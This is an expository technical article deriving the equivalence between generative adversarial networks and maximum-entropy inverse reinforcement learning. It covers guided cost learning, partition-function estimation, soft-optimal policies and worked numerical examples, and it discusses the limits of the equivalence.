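# The equivalence between generative adversarial networks and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and when it holds

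## What are generative adversarial networks and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble a given collection, such as photographs of faces. It trains two neural networks together, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real or generated. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method from robotics and control, infers a reward function from recordings of someone performing a task. The reward function is a numerical score that the person's behaviour appears to maximise. The maximum-entropy version of IRL treats the recordings as random draws in which higher-scoring behaviour is more likely.

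The two methods were developed in separate literatures. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that guided cost learning, an algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL, is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's probability density as an extra input. A discriminator of that form contains a reward function, so training it to distinguish generated samples from demonstrations also fits the reward function to the demonstrations. How much this result establishes depends on the details of both methods, especially which probabilities each can compute.

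### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into a sample x = G(z). Because z is random, x is too, and we write q(x) for its probability density and p(x) for the density of the real data. The discriminator D takes a sample x from either source and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data.

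Training the discriminator is ordinary two-class classification with the cross-entropy loss

L(D) = E_p[−log D(x)] + E_q[−log(1 − D(x))]

where E_p means the average over samples from p. The loss punishes confident mistakes: a real sample adds 0.01 when D(x) = 0.99 and 4.6 when D(x) = 0.01. Some texts, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) among them, put a factor of one half before each term, which leaves the minimum where it was.

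For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. As an integral, the loss is

∫ [−p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

Suppose that D can take any value at each x, whatever its values elsewhere. One can then minimise the integrand point by point. Fix x, write y for D(x), and set the derivative to zero: −p/y + q/(1 − y) = 0. The solution is y = p/(p + q), and since the second derivative is positive, it is a minimum. Hence the best discriminator is

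D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If an image is three times as likely under the data as under the generator, the discriminator's best output is 3/4. Rearranging gives D/(1 − D) = p/q, so a perfect discriminator encodes the ratio of the two densities, but not either density by itself. Real networks only approximate this ratio, because they have limited capacity and see finitely many samples. Where p and q are both zero, the formula does not constrain D.

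Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the best discriminator into the loss and obtained log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. A generator that maximizes this loss therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

Several losses can train the generator. The original one is E_q[log(1 − D(x))], which is the generator-dependent part of the discriminator's loss with its sign reversed. It gives little signal early on, when the fakes are easy to spot. To see why, let ℓ = log(D/(1 − D)) be the discriminator's log-odds that a sample is real. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to ℓ is −D, which is almost zero when D is almost zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D instead, whose slope, −(1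 − D), is then close to −1. Finn and colleagues, in their paper on the equivalence, use the sum of the two:

L(G) = E_q[log(1 − D(x)) − log D(x)] = −E_q[ℓ(x)]

With the best discriminator, ℓ equals log p − log q, and the summed loss becomes E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is also zero only when q = p.

In practice, training alternates between the two networks without bringing either to its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step, whereas their convergence proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum every round. Their generator also had no explicit density, so one could draw images from it but not compute how probable a particular image was.

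### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states and actions. At step t, an agent in state s_t (say, a car at a junction) takes an action a_t (a left turn), and the environment moves to a new state according to its dynamics, P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T) is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its probability under a policy is the product of the first state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition.

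A reward function r(s, a) scores each step, and the cost c(s, a) is its negative. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

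That set always has many members. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards can also fit the demonstrations equally well but differ in states that the demonstrator never visited. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Human error adds another difficulty. If a driver sometimes takes a slightly worse route, there may be no reward, apart from trivial ones such as zero, that makes every recorded trip optimal.

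### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both troubles by modelling a probability distribution over whole trajectories. They required the model to match the demonstrator's average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions do so. Among them they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond what the data require. For an environment without randomness, the result is

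p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z

Here c_θ(τ) is the total cost along the trajectory, θ is the cost's adjustable parameters, and Z, the partition function, is the sum or integral of exp(−c_θ(τ)) over all trajectories that the dynamics allow. Random dynamics complicate the formula and, as discussed later, affect what one can recover. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7, so mistakes have a low but nonzero probability.

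Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. Because the maximum-entropy model normalises over whole trajectories, it gives each route a probability of one third. A model that normalises at each junction splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the route with its own first turn gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driven route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time and 77.7% for the best competing IRL model. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes. The learned costs could not be checked against the drivers' real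 preferences, because those were unknown.

The fitting method is maximum likelihood: choose θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. If p now stands for the demonstrator's trajectory distribution, the quantity to minimise is the average negative log-probability,

L(θ) = E_p[−log p_θ(τ)] = E_p[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

The gradient of the first term is the average cost gradient on the data. For the second, differentiate under the integral:

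∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇c_θ(τ) exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = −E_{p_θ}[∇c_θ(τ)]

since exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z is the model's own density. Together,

∇L(θ) = E_p[∇c_θ(τ)] − E_{p_θ}[∇c_θ(τ)]

A step down this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrated behavior and raises the cost of behavior that is likely under the current model. The two effects cancel when the averages are equal. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's average feature counts and the model's. These counts match at the optimum, which is the requirement Ziebart and colleagues started from.

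### The partition function and energy-based models

The second average in the gradient, like Z, runs over every possible trajectory. With ten actions available at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route on a road map by working backwards from the destination, computing for each state the summed weight of all ways to continue from there. This dynamic-programming method requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states, and neither condition holds for a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects.

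The same obstacle arises in energy-based models more generally. An energy-based model gives each sample x an energy E_θ(x) and a probability exp(−E_θ(x))/Z, so its samples follow a Boltzmann distribution. Maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which the samples are trajectories and the energy is the cost. Researchers often estimate the gradient of such a model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk that spends more time among low-energy samples. The walk can take arbitrarily long to cross between separate low-energy regions. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the fact that GANs don't need Markov chains as one of their advantages.

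### Importance sampling and guided cost learning

Importance sampling estimates Z from any distribution q(τ) that one can both sample from and evaluate. Multiply and divide by q inside the integral:

Z = ∫ q(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ) dτ = E_q[exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ)]

Averaging the weights w = exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories τ drawn from q estimates the partition function. The same weights convert averages under q into averages under the model, which gives the gradient term that depends on the model.

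The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. Suppose there are three trajectories whose values of exp(−c) are 6, 3 and 1, so that Z = 10. If q picks each trajectory with probability 1/3, the weights exp(−c)/q are 18, 9 and 3, and the average over a moderate number of draws is close to 10. If q picks the first trajectory only once in a hundred draws and the other two equally often, the weights are 600, about 6 and about 2. Most small batches then miss the first trajectory and give estimates near 4, while an occasional batch gives one that is far too high. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every weight is 10, so a single draw gives Z exactly. The ideal q is therefore proportional to exp(−c_θ(τ)), which makes it the model distribution.

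Nobody can set up that ideal in advance, because the cost is what one is trying to learn. Earlier sampling methods used a uniform q or one close to the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let q be the trajectory distribution of a policy and improved the policy while they fitted the cost, here a neural network. Each round of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to a pool of samples.
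2. Update the cost by gradient steps on L(θ), with demonstrations for the first average and importance-weighted samples for the second.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning against the updated cost.

The policy step, in its maximum-entropy form, minimises

E_q[c_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)]

that is, expected cost minus the entropy of q. This quantity equals the KL divergence of q from p_θ, minus log Z, and log Z does not depend on q. Lowering it therefore moves the sampler towards the ideal one. The policy need not reach the optimum in each round, since the importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch, and this spares the algorithm a full control problem after every change to the cost. At the end it returns both a cost function and a policy that performs the task. A policy has explicit action probabilities, so unlike the original GAN generator it comes with a density. The transition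 probabilities inside q(τ) may be unknown, but they do not depend on θ and cancel out of the likelihood ratios.

With small batches, Finn and colleagues had to include demonstrations among the samples for Z, because otherwise the objective could fall without limit and often did. If no sample lies near the demonstrations, the optimiser can keep lowering their cost while barely changing the estimate of Z. Including them means the samples come from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy trajectories, so the denominator of each weight becomes ½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ), where p̃ is a rough estimate of the demonstrator's density. The guided cost learning paper fits a Gaussian for p̃. The proof of equivalence with GANs also uses this mixture, but with the current model p_θ as p̃.

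### Soft values and the soft-optimal policy

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, while an agent has to choose one action at a time. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derives a step-by-step version, which *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) develops at length. Causal entropy is the expected sum of −log π(a_t | s_t) over the episode. It measures how random the agent's choices are, each given only what the agent knows at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. An agent that maximised the entropy of the entire trajectory would favour actions just because their outcomes were uncertain (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

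The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. Two functions describe it. With s′ for the next state and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

V is the soft value of a state, the expected future reward plus entropy from there on, and Q is the corresponding value once the agent has settled on its next action. To find the policy, consider a single state and choose action probabilities that maximise the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s). The answer is to make π proportional to exp Q. Dividing by the sum so that the probabilities add up to one gives π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), or

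log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, the value of an action relative to the value of its state. Substituting it into the average gives V(s), which confirms the meaning of V.

If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, and the agent picks them with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. With Q-values of 10 and 0, it picks the first more than 99.99% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the formula for V as a soft maximum when values are small that approaches the ordinary, hard maximum as they grow.

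If the environment is deterministic and γ = 1, this policy reproduces the trajectory model exactly. Each step adds log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) to the trajectory's log-probability. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the summed reward minus V(s_1), the soft value of the starting state. The trajectory therefore has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z with Z = exp V(s_1). Computing the partition function thus amounts to solving the soft control problem, which is why guided cost learning can use reinforcement learning to help estimate it. The same identity limits what behaviour can reveal about the reward. An observer who knew a soft-optimal demonstrator's action probabilities exactly would also know the soft advantage, but the reward appears there only in a sum with the difference between two successive soft values.

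## How can a discriminator contain the reward?

Guided cost learning alternates between fitting a cost and improving a policy, and a GAN alternates between training a discriminator and training a generator. To compare them, let the GAN's samples be trajectories. The policy takes the place of the generator, with density q(τ), and the demonstrations take the place of the real data, with density p(τ). The best discriminator is then

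D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

A network that outputs D directly has to learn how p compares with q, so its output depends on both the demonstrator's behaviour and the current policy's, and the latter has no bearing on the demonstrator's reward. But a policy has explicit action probabilities, so we can compute its contribution instead of learning it. Finn and colleagues based their equivalence on this observation, putting the known q into the formula and leaving only p for the network to learn.

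### The structured discriminator

Let p_θ be the learned estimate of p, and give it the Boltzmann form of maximum-entropy IRL, exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z. The discriminator becomes

D_θ(τ) = (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Z is now a single trainable number. It starts out wrong, and training adjusts it along with the cost parameters θ.

The formula looks unusual for a classifier, but dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives a familiar one:

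D_θ(τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(c_θ(τ) + log Z + log q(τ))) = σ(−c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability. In most two-class neural classifiers, the network produces a number, the last layer adds a trainable constant called the bias, and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability. The structured discriminator does the same, with minus the cost as the network's number and −log Z as the bias, except that it also subtracts log q(τ) before applying the sigmoid. Finn and colleagues call the bias log Z, but under their own formula for D it is −log Z, as Dai and Du (2026) write in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. The sign error is harmless in practice because training learns the same bias under either label.

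Computing log q(τ) only requires adding up log π(a_t | s_t), the log-probabilities that the policy gave to its own actions, over the episode. The first-state and transition probabilities cancel out of D, as they do in guided cost learning.

The cost c_θ and log Z affect D only through the sum −c_θ − log Z, so adding a constant to every trajectory's cost and subtracting it from log Z leaves D unchanged. The discriminator can therefore determine differences in cost between trajectories, but not their absolute level. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) merge the two terms into one learned function f_θ(τ), which equals the reward plus a constant at the optimum. They also named the algorithm GAN-GCL, for guided cost learning carried out as a GAN.

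Noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method, already used a classifier of this form. The classifier contains a model of the data and is trained to separate real data from artificial noise whose density is known. Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues, in *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (2019), explain that the method avoids computing the normalising constant by treating it as a parameter, as GAN-GCL does with Z. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, in *f-GAN* (2016), describe noise-contrastive estimation as a GAN with a fixed generator. The fixed noise is a weakness because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, learning slows dramatically once the model is approximately right about even a small subset of the variables. In GAN-GCL, the noise comes from the policy, which improves during training.

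### The bias estimates the partition function

Finn and colleagues prove the equivalence by showing three facts. The best value of Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. At that value, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to θ equals the gradient in guided cost learning. The generator's loss is expected cost minus entropy, plus a constant.

The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy trajectories, so its inputs come from the mixture μ = ½p + ½q. Let μ̃ = ½p_θ + ½q be the estimate of this mixture that uses the current model. Then D_θ = p_θ/(2μ̃) and 1 − D_θ = q/(2μ̃). Taking logarithms,

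−log D_θ = c_θ + log Z + log 2μ̃

−log(1 − D_θ) = −log q + log 2μ̃

The discriminator's loss averages the first line over p and the second over q. Adding the two averages gives

L(θ, Z) = E_p[c_θ] + log Z − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃] + 2 log 2

Finn and colleagues omit the final constant, which affects no gradient. To find the best Z, differentiate. Z appears in the second term and, through p_θ, in μ̃, whose derivative is −exp(−c_θ)/(2Z²). Setting the total to zero,

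1/Z − (1/Z²) E_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)] = 0

and so

Z = E_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)]

This is guided cost learning's estimate of the partition function, where the samples come from the equal mixture and the current model p_θ serves as the rough estimate of the demonstrator's density. The best Z satisfies this equation, but the equation doesn't give its value in one step because μ̃ also contains Z. Gradient descent on the bias finds the solution, which is unique because the loss is convex in the bias.

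Because exp(−c_θ)/(Zμ̃) equals 2D_θ, dividing the equation by Z gives E_μ[D_θ] = ½. With the right bias, then, the discriminator's average output equals the fraction of its inputs that are demonstrations, which is one half. Any logistic regression with a bias term has this property at its optimum. In the structured discriminator, fitting the bias also estimates Z, an integral over trajectories.

### The classification gradient is the cost gradient

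Now hold Z at its best value and differentiate the loss with respect to θ. Only E_p[c_θ] and the term with μ̃ depend on θ, and ∇μ̃ = −½p_θ∇c_θ. Hence

∇L = E_p[∇c_θ] − E_μ[(p_θ/μ̃)∇c_θ]

Guided cost learning minimises

E_p[c_θ] + log E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃]

An importance sampler treats the density in the denominator as a given number, so μ̃ stays fixed during differentiation, a choice the next section examines. The gradient is

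E_p[∇c_θ] − E_μ[exp(−c_θ)∇c_θ/μ̃] / E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃]

The last denominator is the optimal Z, and exp(−c_θ)/Z is p_θ, so the two gradients are equal. A gradient step on the discriminator therefore updates the cost as guided cost learning would.

One can also write the gradient in terms of the discriminator's output. Since p_θ/μ̃ = 2D_θ, splitting μ into its two halves gives

∇L = E_p[(1 − D_θ)∇c_θ] − E_q[D_θ∇c_θ]

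A gradient step lowers the cost of each demonstration in proportion to 1 − D_θ, the discriminator's probability that the demonstration was generated. It raises the cost of each policy trajectory in proportion to D_θ, the discriminator's probability that the trajectory is real. Both are probabilities of the wrong label, so examples that the discriminator already classifies correctly and with confidence contribute almost nothing to the step.

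This form also shows how the mixture limits the importance weights. In the earlier example, three trajectories, here called A, B and C, have exp(−c) equal to 6, 3 and 1, so Z = 10. If the policy produces A only once in a hundred draws, a sample of A from the policy alone has weight 600, as before. If the demonstrator follows the model and therefore produces A 60% of the time, A makes up about 30% of the mixture, and its weight is 6/(½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.01) ≈ 19.7. No weight can exceed 2Z = 20, because the weight is 2Z times D_θ and D_θ is a probability. Finn and colleagues had to add demonstrations to the samples in guided cost learning, but a GAN already includes them because its discriminator always trains on both demonstrations and policy samples.

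The match with guided cost learning as used on robots is a little looser, because its samples include trajectories from earlier policies. As Finn and colleagues note, the density used to compute the weights must then be a mixture of all the policies that contributed samples, whereas a standard GAN compares the data only with samples from the current generator.

### The generator minimises cost minus entropy

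The generator's loss in the equivalence is the sum of the two common GAN losses, which is minus the average log-odds. The structured discriminator's log-odds are the sigmoid's input, so the algebra takes one line:

L(G) = E_q[log(1 − D_θ) − log D_θ] = E_q[c_θ] + E_q[log q] + log Z

The first two terms, expected cost minus entropy, are the policy's objective in guided cost learning. Z is part of the discriminator and stays fixed while the generator trains, so log Z is a constant. The entropy term comes from the log q(τ) that the discriminator subtracts, so it doesn't have to be designed separately. Subtracting log q(τ) lowers the score of trajectories the policy already produces often.

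Yu and colleagues restate this result with rewards in place of costs. The generator's loss is then minus the expected reward, minus the entropy, plus log Z, and the policy maximises the score log D − log(1 − D). The background section of the paper by Fu and colleagues prints this score with the opposite sign, but the appendix gives it correctly.

This third fact depends on the choice of loss. If the generator minimised only log(1 − D_θ), as in the original formulation, each trajectory would contribute log q − log(p_θ + q). That expression doesn't separate into a cost term and an entropy term, so the policy step would differ from the one in guided cost learning, even with the same discriminator.

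### Reverse KL instead of Jensen–Shannon

The choice of loss also determines which divergence the generator reduces. The best structured discriminator has p_θ = p, so the generator's loss is KL(q‖p), as derived earlier for the summed loss, rather than the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the original GAN objective. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, while KL(q‖p) grows without limit if the generator often produces samples that are extremely rare in the data.

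The summed loss also has the gradient of KL(q‖p) for a plain discriminator, if the discriminator is optimal for the current generator q₀ and stays fixed during the generator's step. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the loss −log D then has the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(q‖p), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The negative term pushes the two distributions apart. The loss log(1 − D) has the gradient of 2 JSD(q‖p), so adding the two losses cancels that term and leaves the gradient of KL(q‖p).

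That result concerns the gradient at q = q₀, so it describes one small step. With a fixed plain discriminator, the loss is E_q[log q₀ − log p]. A generator that fully minimised it would put all its probability on the trajectory where p/q₀ is largest. If q₀ is uniform over A, B and C and the data probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that trajectory is A. With a structured discriminator, one can recompute log q as the policy changes, so the loss is KL(q‖p) for every q and is smallest when q matches the data probabilities. This matters in guided cost learning, where the policy may take many reinforcement learning steps between cost updates.

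In *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016) independently used the log-odds loss to sharpen low-resolution images. They also proved that it minimises KL(q‖p), and credited Ferenc Huszár, a co-author, with showing this first. They wanted outputs that are probable under the distribution of natural images. Minimising this reverse KL divergence favours such outputs, and its entropy term encourages some diversity.

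The direction of the divergence affects which mistakes the generator makes. A policy that never produces C and chooses A and B with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has a KL(q‖p) of only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Maximum likelihood minimises the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), which is infinite for this policy because it gives zero probability to C, a tenth of the demonstrations. GAN-GCL uses both directions. It learns the cost function by maximum likelihood, which penalises the model for missing any demonstrated behaviour, and trains the policy with the reverse KL, KL(q‖p), which mainly penalises behaviour the model considers unlikely.

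### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrator chooses the earlier trajectories A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the Boltzmann model, a cost difference is a difference in log-probability, so B's cost is log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.693 higher than A's, and C's is log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.792 higher than A's. The table gives the best discriminator against each of two policies, one uniform and one that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

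| Policy | Trajectory | p | q | D | Log-odds | Log-odds + log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.588 | −0.511 |
| Uniform | B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.474 | −0.105 | −1.204 |
| Uniform | C | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.231 | −1.204 | −2.303 |
| Non-uniform | A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.182 | −0.511 |
| Non-uniform | B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.429 | −0.288 | −1.204 |
| Non-uniform | C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −2.303 |

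With the uniform policy, the raw log-odds give the right cost differences, because log q is the same for all three trajectories and cancels. With the non-uniform policy, they rank C above B. The policy produces C exactly as often as the demonstrator does, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for C and the log-odds are zero. The policy produces B more often than the demonstrator does, so B's log-odds are negative. Anyone who used these log-odds as a reward would conclude that the demonstrator prefers C to B, although it chooses B three times as often.

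Adding log q back removes the distortion, so the last column is the same for both policies, with differences of 0.693 and 1.792. Its entries are log p, which equals −c − log Z under the Boltzmann model. The structured discriminator subtracts log q just before the sigmoid, so the network and its bias must together produce the values in the last column for the classification to be correct.

The raw log-odds describe a correction to the current policy, since p(τ) equals q(τ) multiplied by the exponential of the log-odds. In their tutorial, Dai and Du call a model of this kind, a base density times a learned correction, a residual energy-based model. As the policy approaches the demonstrator, the correction shrinks to nothing. At q = p every D is ½ and every log-odds value is zero, so a perfectly trained plain discriminator no longer distinguishes A from C, although the cost inside a structured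 discriminator still does. Fu and colleagues object to the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method without the structured form, because it outputs ½ everywhere at the optimum and so cannot serve as a reward.

### The best discriminator does not depend on the generator

The best plain discriminator changes whenever the generator does. Moving from the uniform to the non-uniform policy shifts the correct log-odds for C from −1.204 to 0, and a plain network has to relearn them. The best structured discriminator satisfies exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z = p(τ), which does not involve q, so its cost and bias can stay the same, as the identical last columns in the table show. Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence from the generator may make training significantly more stable, but they offer no evidence on stability.

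The independence holds only if the policy gives some probability to every trajectory that the demonstrator might produce. With the policy that never produces C, the discriminator's best output for C is 1. Any finite cost for C gives that output, so the discriminator does not constrain that cost. A policy that gives every action nonzero probability meets the condition in principle, but a trajectory may be so improbable under the policy that no batch ever contains it.

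The generator still affects how easily training reaches the optimum. If its samples look nothing like the data, a crude model separates them almost perfectly, and the gradient vanishes before the cost has captured much detail. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with images. Their generator was a normalising flow, a network built from invertible steps that make each sample's density computable. After they had trained the flow by maximum likelihood, an energy-based classifier could still easily tell its images from real ones, so they trained the two models together. They describe log q as a bias that differs from example to example. A plain discriminator needs to represent only the difference between the flow and the data, but they point out that with this bias the energy must also represent everything the flow has learned.

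Gao and colleagues compare their energy to GAN-GCL's cost function and their flow to its policy, but the flow has a different objective from the policy. It minimises the same classification objective that the energy-based model maximises, so it approximately reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Only the discriminator's half of the equivalence therefore applies to their method.

### Other energy-based models

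Nothing in the proof depends on time steps or actions. With any sample x in place of τ and any energy E_θ(x) in place of the cost, the same argument gives a way to train an energy-based model with a GAN, provided that the generator has a computable density. Finn and colleagues draw this conclusion in a separate section of their paper, but two of its formulas have the wrong signs. They print the discriminator as σ(E_θ(x) − log q(x)), with a trainable bias inside the sigmoid. Under their own definition p_θ(x) = exp(−E_θ(x))/Z, it should be

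D_θ(x) = σ(−E_θ(x) − log q(x) + b), with b = −log Z

Similarly, the loss for the energy should be E_p[E_θ(x)] plus the logarithm of the estimated partition function, but the paper puts a minus sign before both terms. The generator's loss, expected energy minus entropy, is correct as printed. Code that followed all three formulas literally would train the discriminator to assign high energy to real data and the generator to produce samples with low energy, so the generator would move away from the data. The errors do not affect the proof for trajectories, where the signs are correct.

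### Why train adversarially if the density is available?

A generator with a computable density can be trained without a discriminator, by choosing the parameters that make the data as probable as possible. In control, this amounts to behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns by supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Finn and colleagues give two reasons why this may work worse than adversarial training. First, a cloned policy that makes a small mistake reaches states slightly unlike the recorded ones, where it is more likely to make another, so the errors compound. Second, a generator that is too simple to represent the whole data distribution still has to cover all of it, because maximum likelihood penalizes every omission, and so it also puts probability on the empty regions between clusters. In the adversarial method, the cost function is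 fitted by maximum likelihood instead, and a flexible cost function is usually easier to design than an equally flexible generator. The generator can then concentrate on behaviour that the cost function rates as likely, which gives less diverse samples but fewer implausible ones.

Finn and colleagues base this argument on earlier experience with IRL. Guided cost learning had succeeded where direct imitation failed, and it is a kind of GAN, so they reason that adversarial training can also help other generators with known densities. Their paper contains the proof but no experiments. The robot experiments with guided cost learning used a Gaussian estimate of the demonstrator's density, so they did not test the exact algorithm in the theorem. In 2017, Fu and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first test of GAN-GCL and found that it learned poorly, for reasons related to judging whole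 trajectories at once.

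## Is training the discriminator the same as maximising likelihood?

The equivalence proof shows that training the discriminator matches guided cost learning, which only approximates maximum likelihood. Discriminator training is therefore only as close to maximum likelihood as that approximation is. In two situations, it matches maximum likelihood exactly, up to a constant factor. Otherwise, a step of discriminator training can move the cost in the wrong direction.

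### Which gradients are equal

Finn and colleagues make three choices so that the two gradients agree. They set Z to the value that minimises the discriminator's loss, use the current model as the estimate p̃ of the demonstrator's density, and do not differentiate the importance weights. In practice, Z is only roughly at its minimising value, because training updates it by gradient steps along with θ.

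The choice about the weights looks arbitrary, since the model appears in them and depends on θ. But the weights describe where the samples came from, and changing θ does not change that. Differentiating them would also do harm. With Z held fixed, it would replace the gradient E_p[∇c_θ] − 2E_μ[D_θ∇c_θ] with

E_p[∇c_θ] − 2E_μ[D_θ(1 − D_θ)∇c_θ]

Suppose training has succeeded, so that the model, the policy and the demonstrator all have the same distribution and D_θ is ½ everywhere. The original gradient is then zero, as it should be. The altered gradient is ½E_p[∇c_θ], so following it would keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations.

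To compare the discriminator with maximum likelihood, we need to separate two quantities that the proof calls Z. Let Z_θ be the true partition function of the current cost and Z the discriminator's trainable number. Then p_θ = exp(−c_θ)/Z_θ is a proper distribution, while m = exp(−c_θ)/Z, the quantity inside the discriminator, adds up to one only if Z is right. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood is

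∫ (p − p_θ) ∇c_θ dτ

The discriminator's gradient was E_p[(1 − D_θ)∇c_θ] − E_q[D_θ∇c_θ]. Substituting D_θ = m/(m + q) turns it into

∫ [q/(q + m)] (p − m) ∇c_θ dτ

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive the same expression for classifiers of this kind in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*. The expression differs from the likelihood gradient because m may have the wrong scale and because it includes the factor q/(q + m), which is small for trajectories that the policy produces much less often than the model predicts.

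### Is the estimate of Z unbiased?

Finn and colleagues state that a known generator density gives an unbiased estimate of the partition function, without any assumptions about the generator. Importance sampling is unbiased if one divides by the density the samples came from. Half of the samples here are demonstrations, so that density is ½p + ½q. Because p is unknown, the weights use ½m + ½q instead.

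The best Z equals Z_θ if the equation for the best Z holds with m = p_θ, which requires

∫ p_θ (p + q)/(p_θ + q) dτ = 1

If the model fits the data, p_θ = p, the fraction is one and the condition holds. It also holds if the policy matches the current model, q = p_θ, because the integrand is then ½(p + q). Otherwise it could hold only by coincidence, so the estimate relies on one of these two assumptions.

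The trajectories A, B and C from the earlier example show the size of the error. The demonstrator chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the cost is still untrained and exp(−c) = 1 for all three, so Z_θ = 3. Against the uniform policy, which matches this model, the best Z is 3. Against a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, solving the equation numerically gives Z ≈ 2.49, which is 17% too low. The discriminator's m is then 0.40 for each trajectory, which adds up to 1.20. These figures use exact averages, so more samples would not reduce the error.

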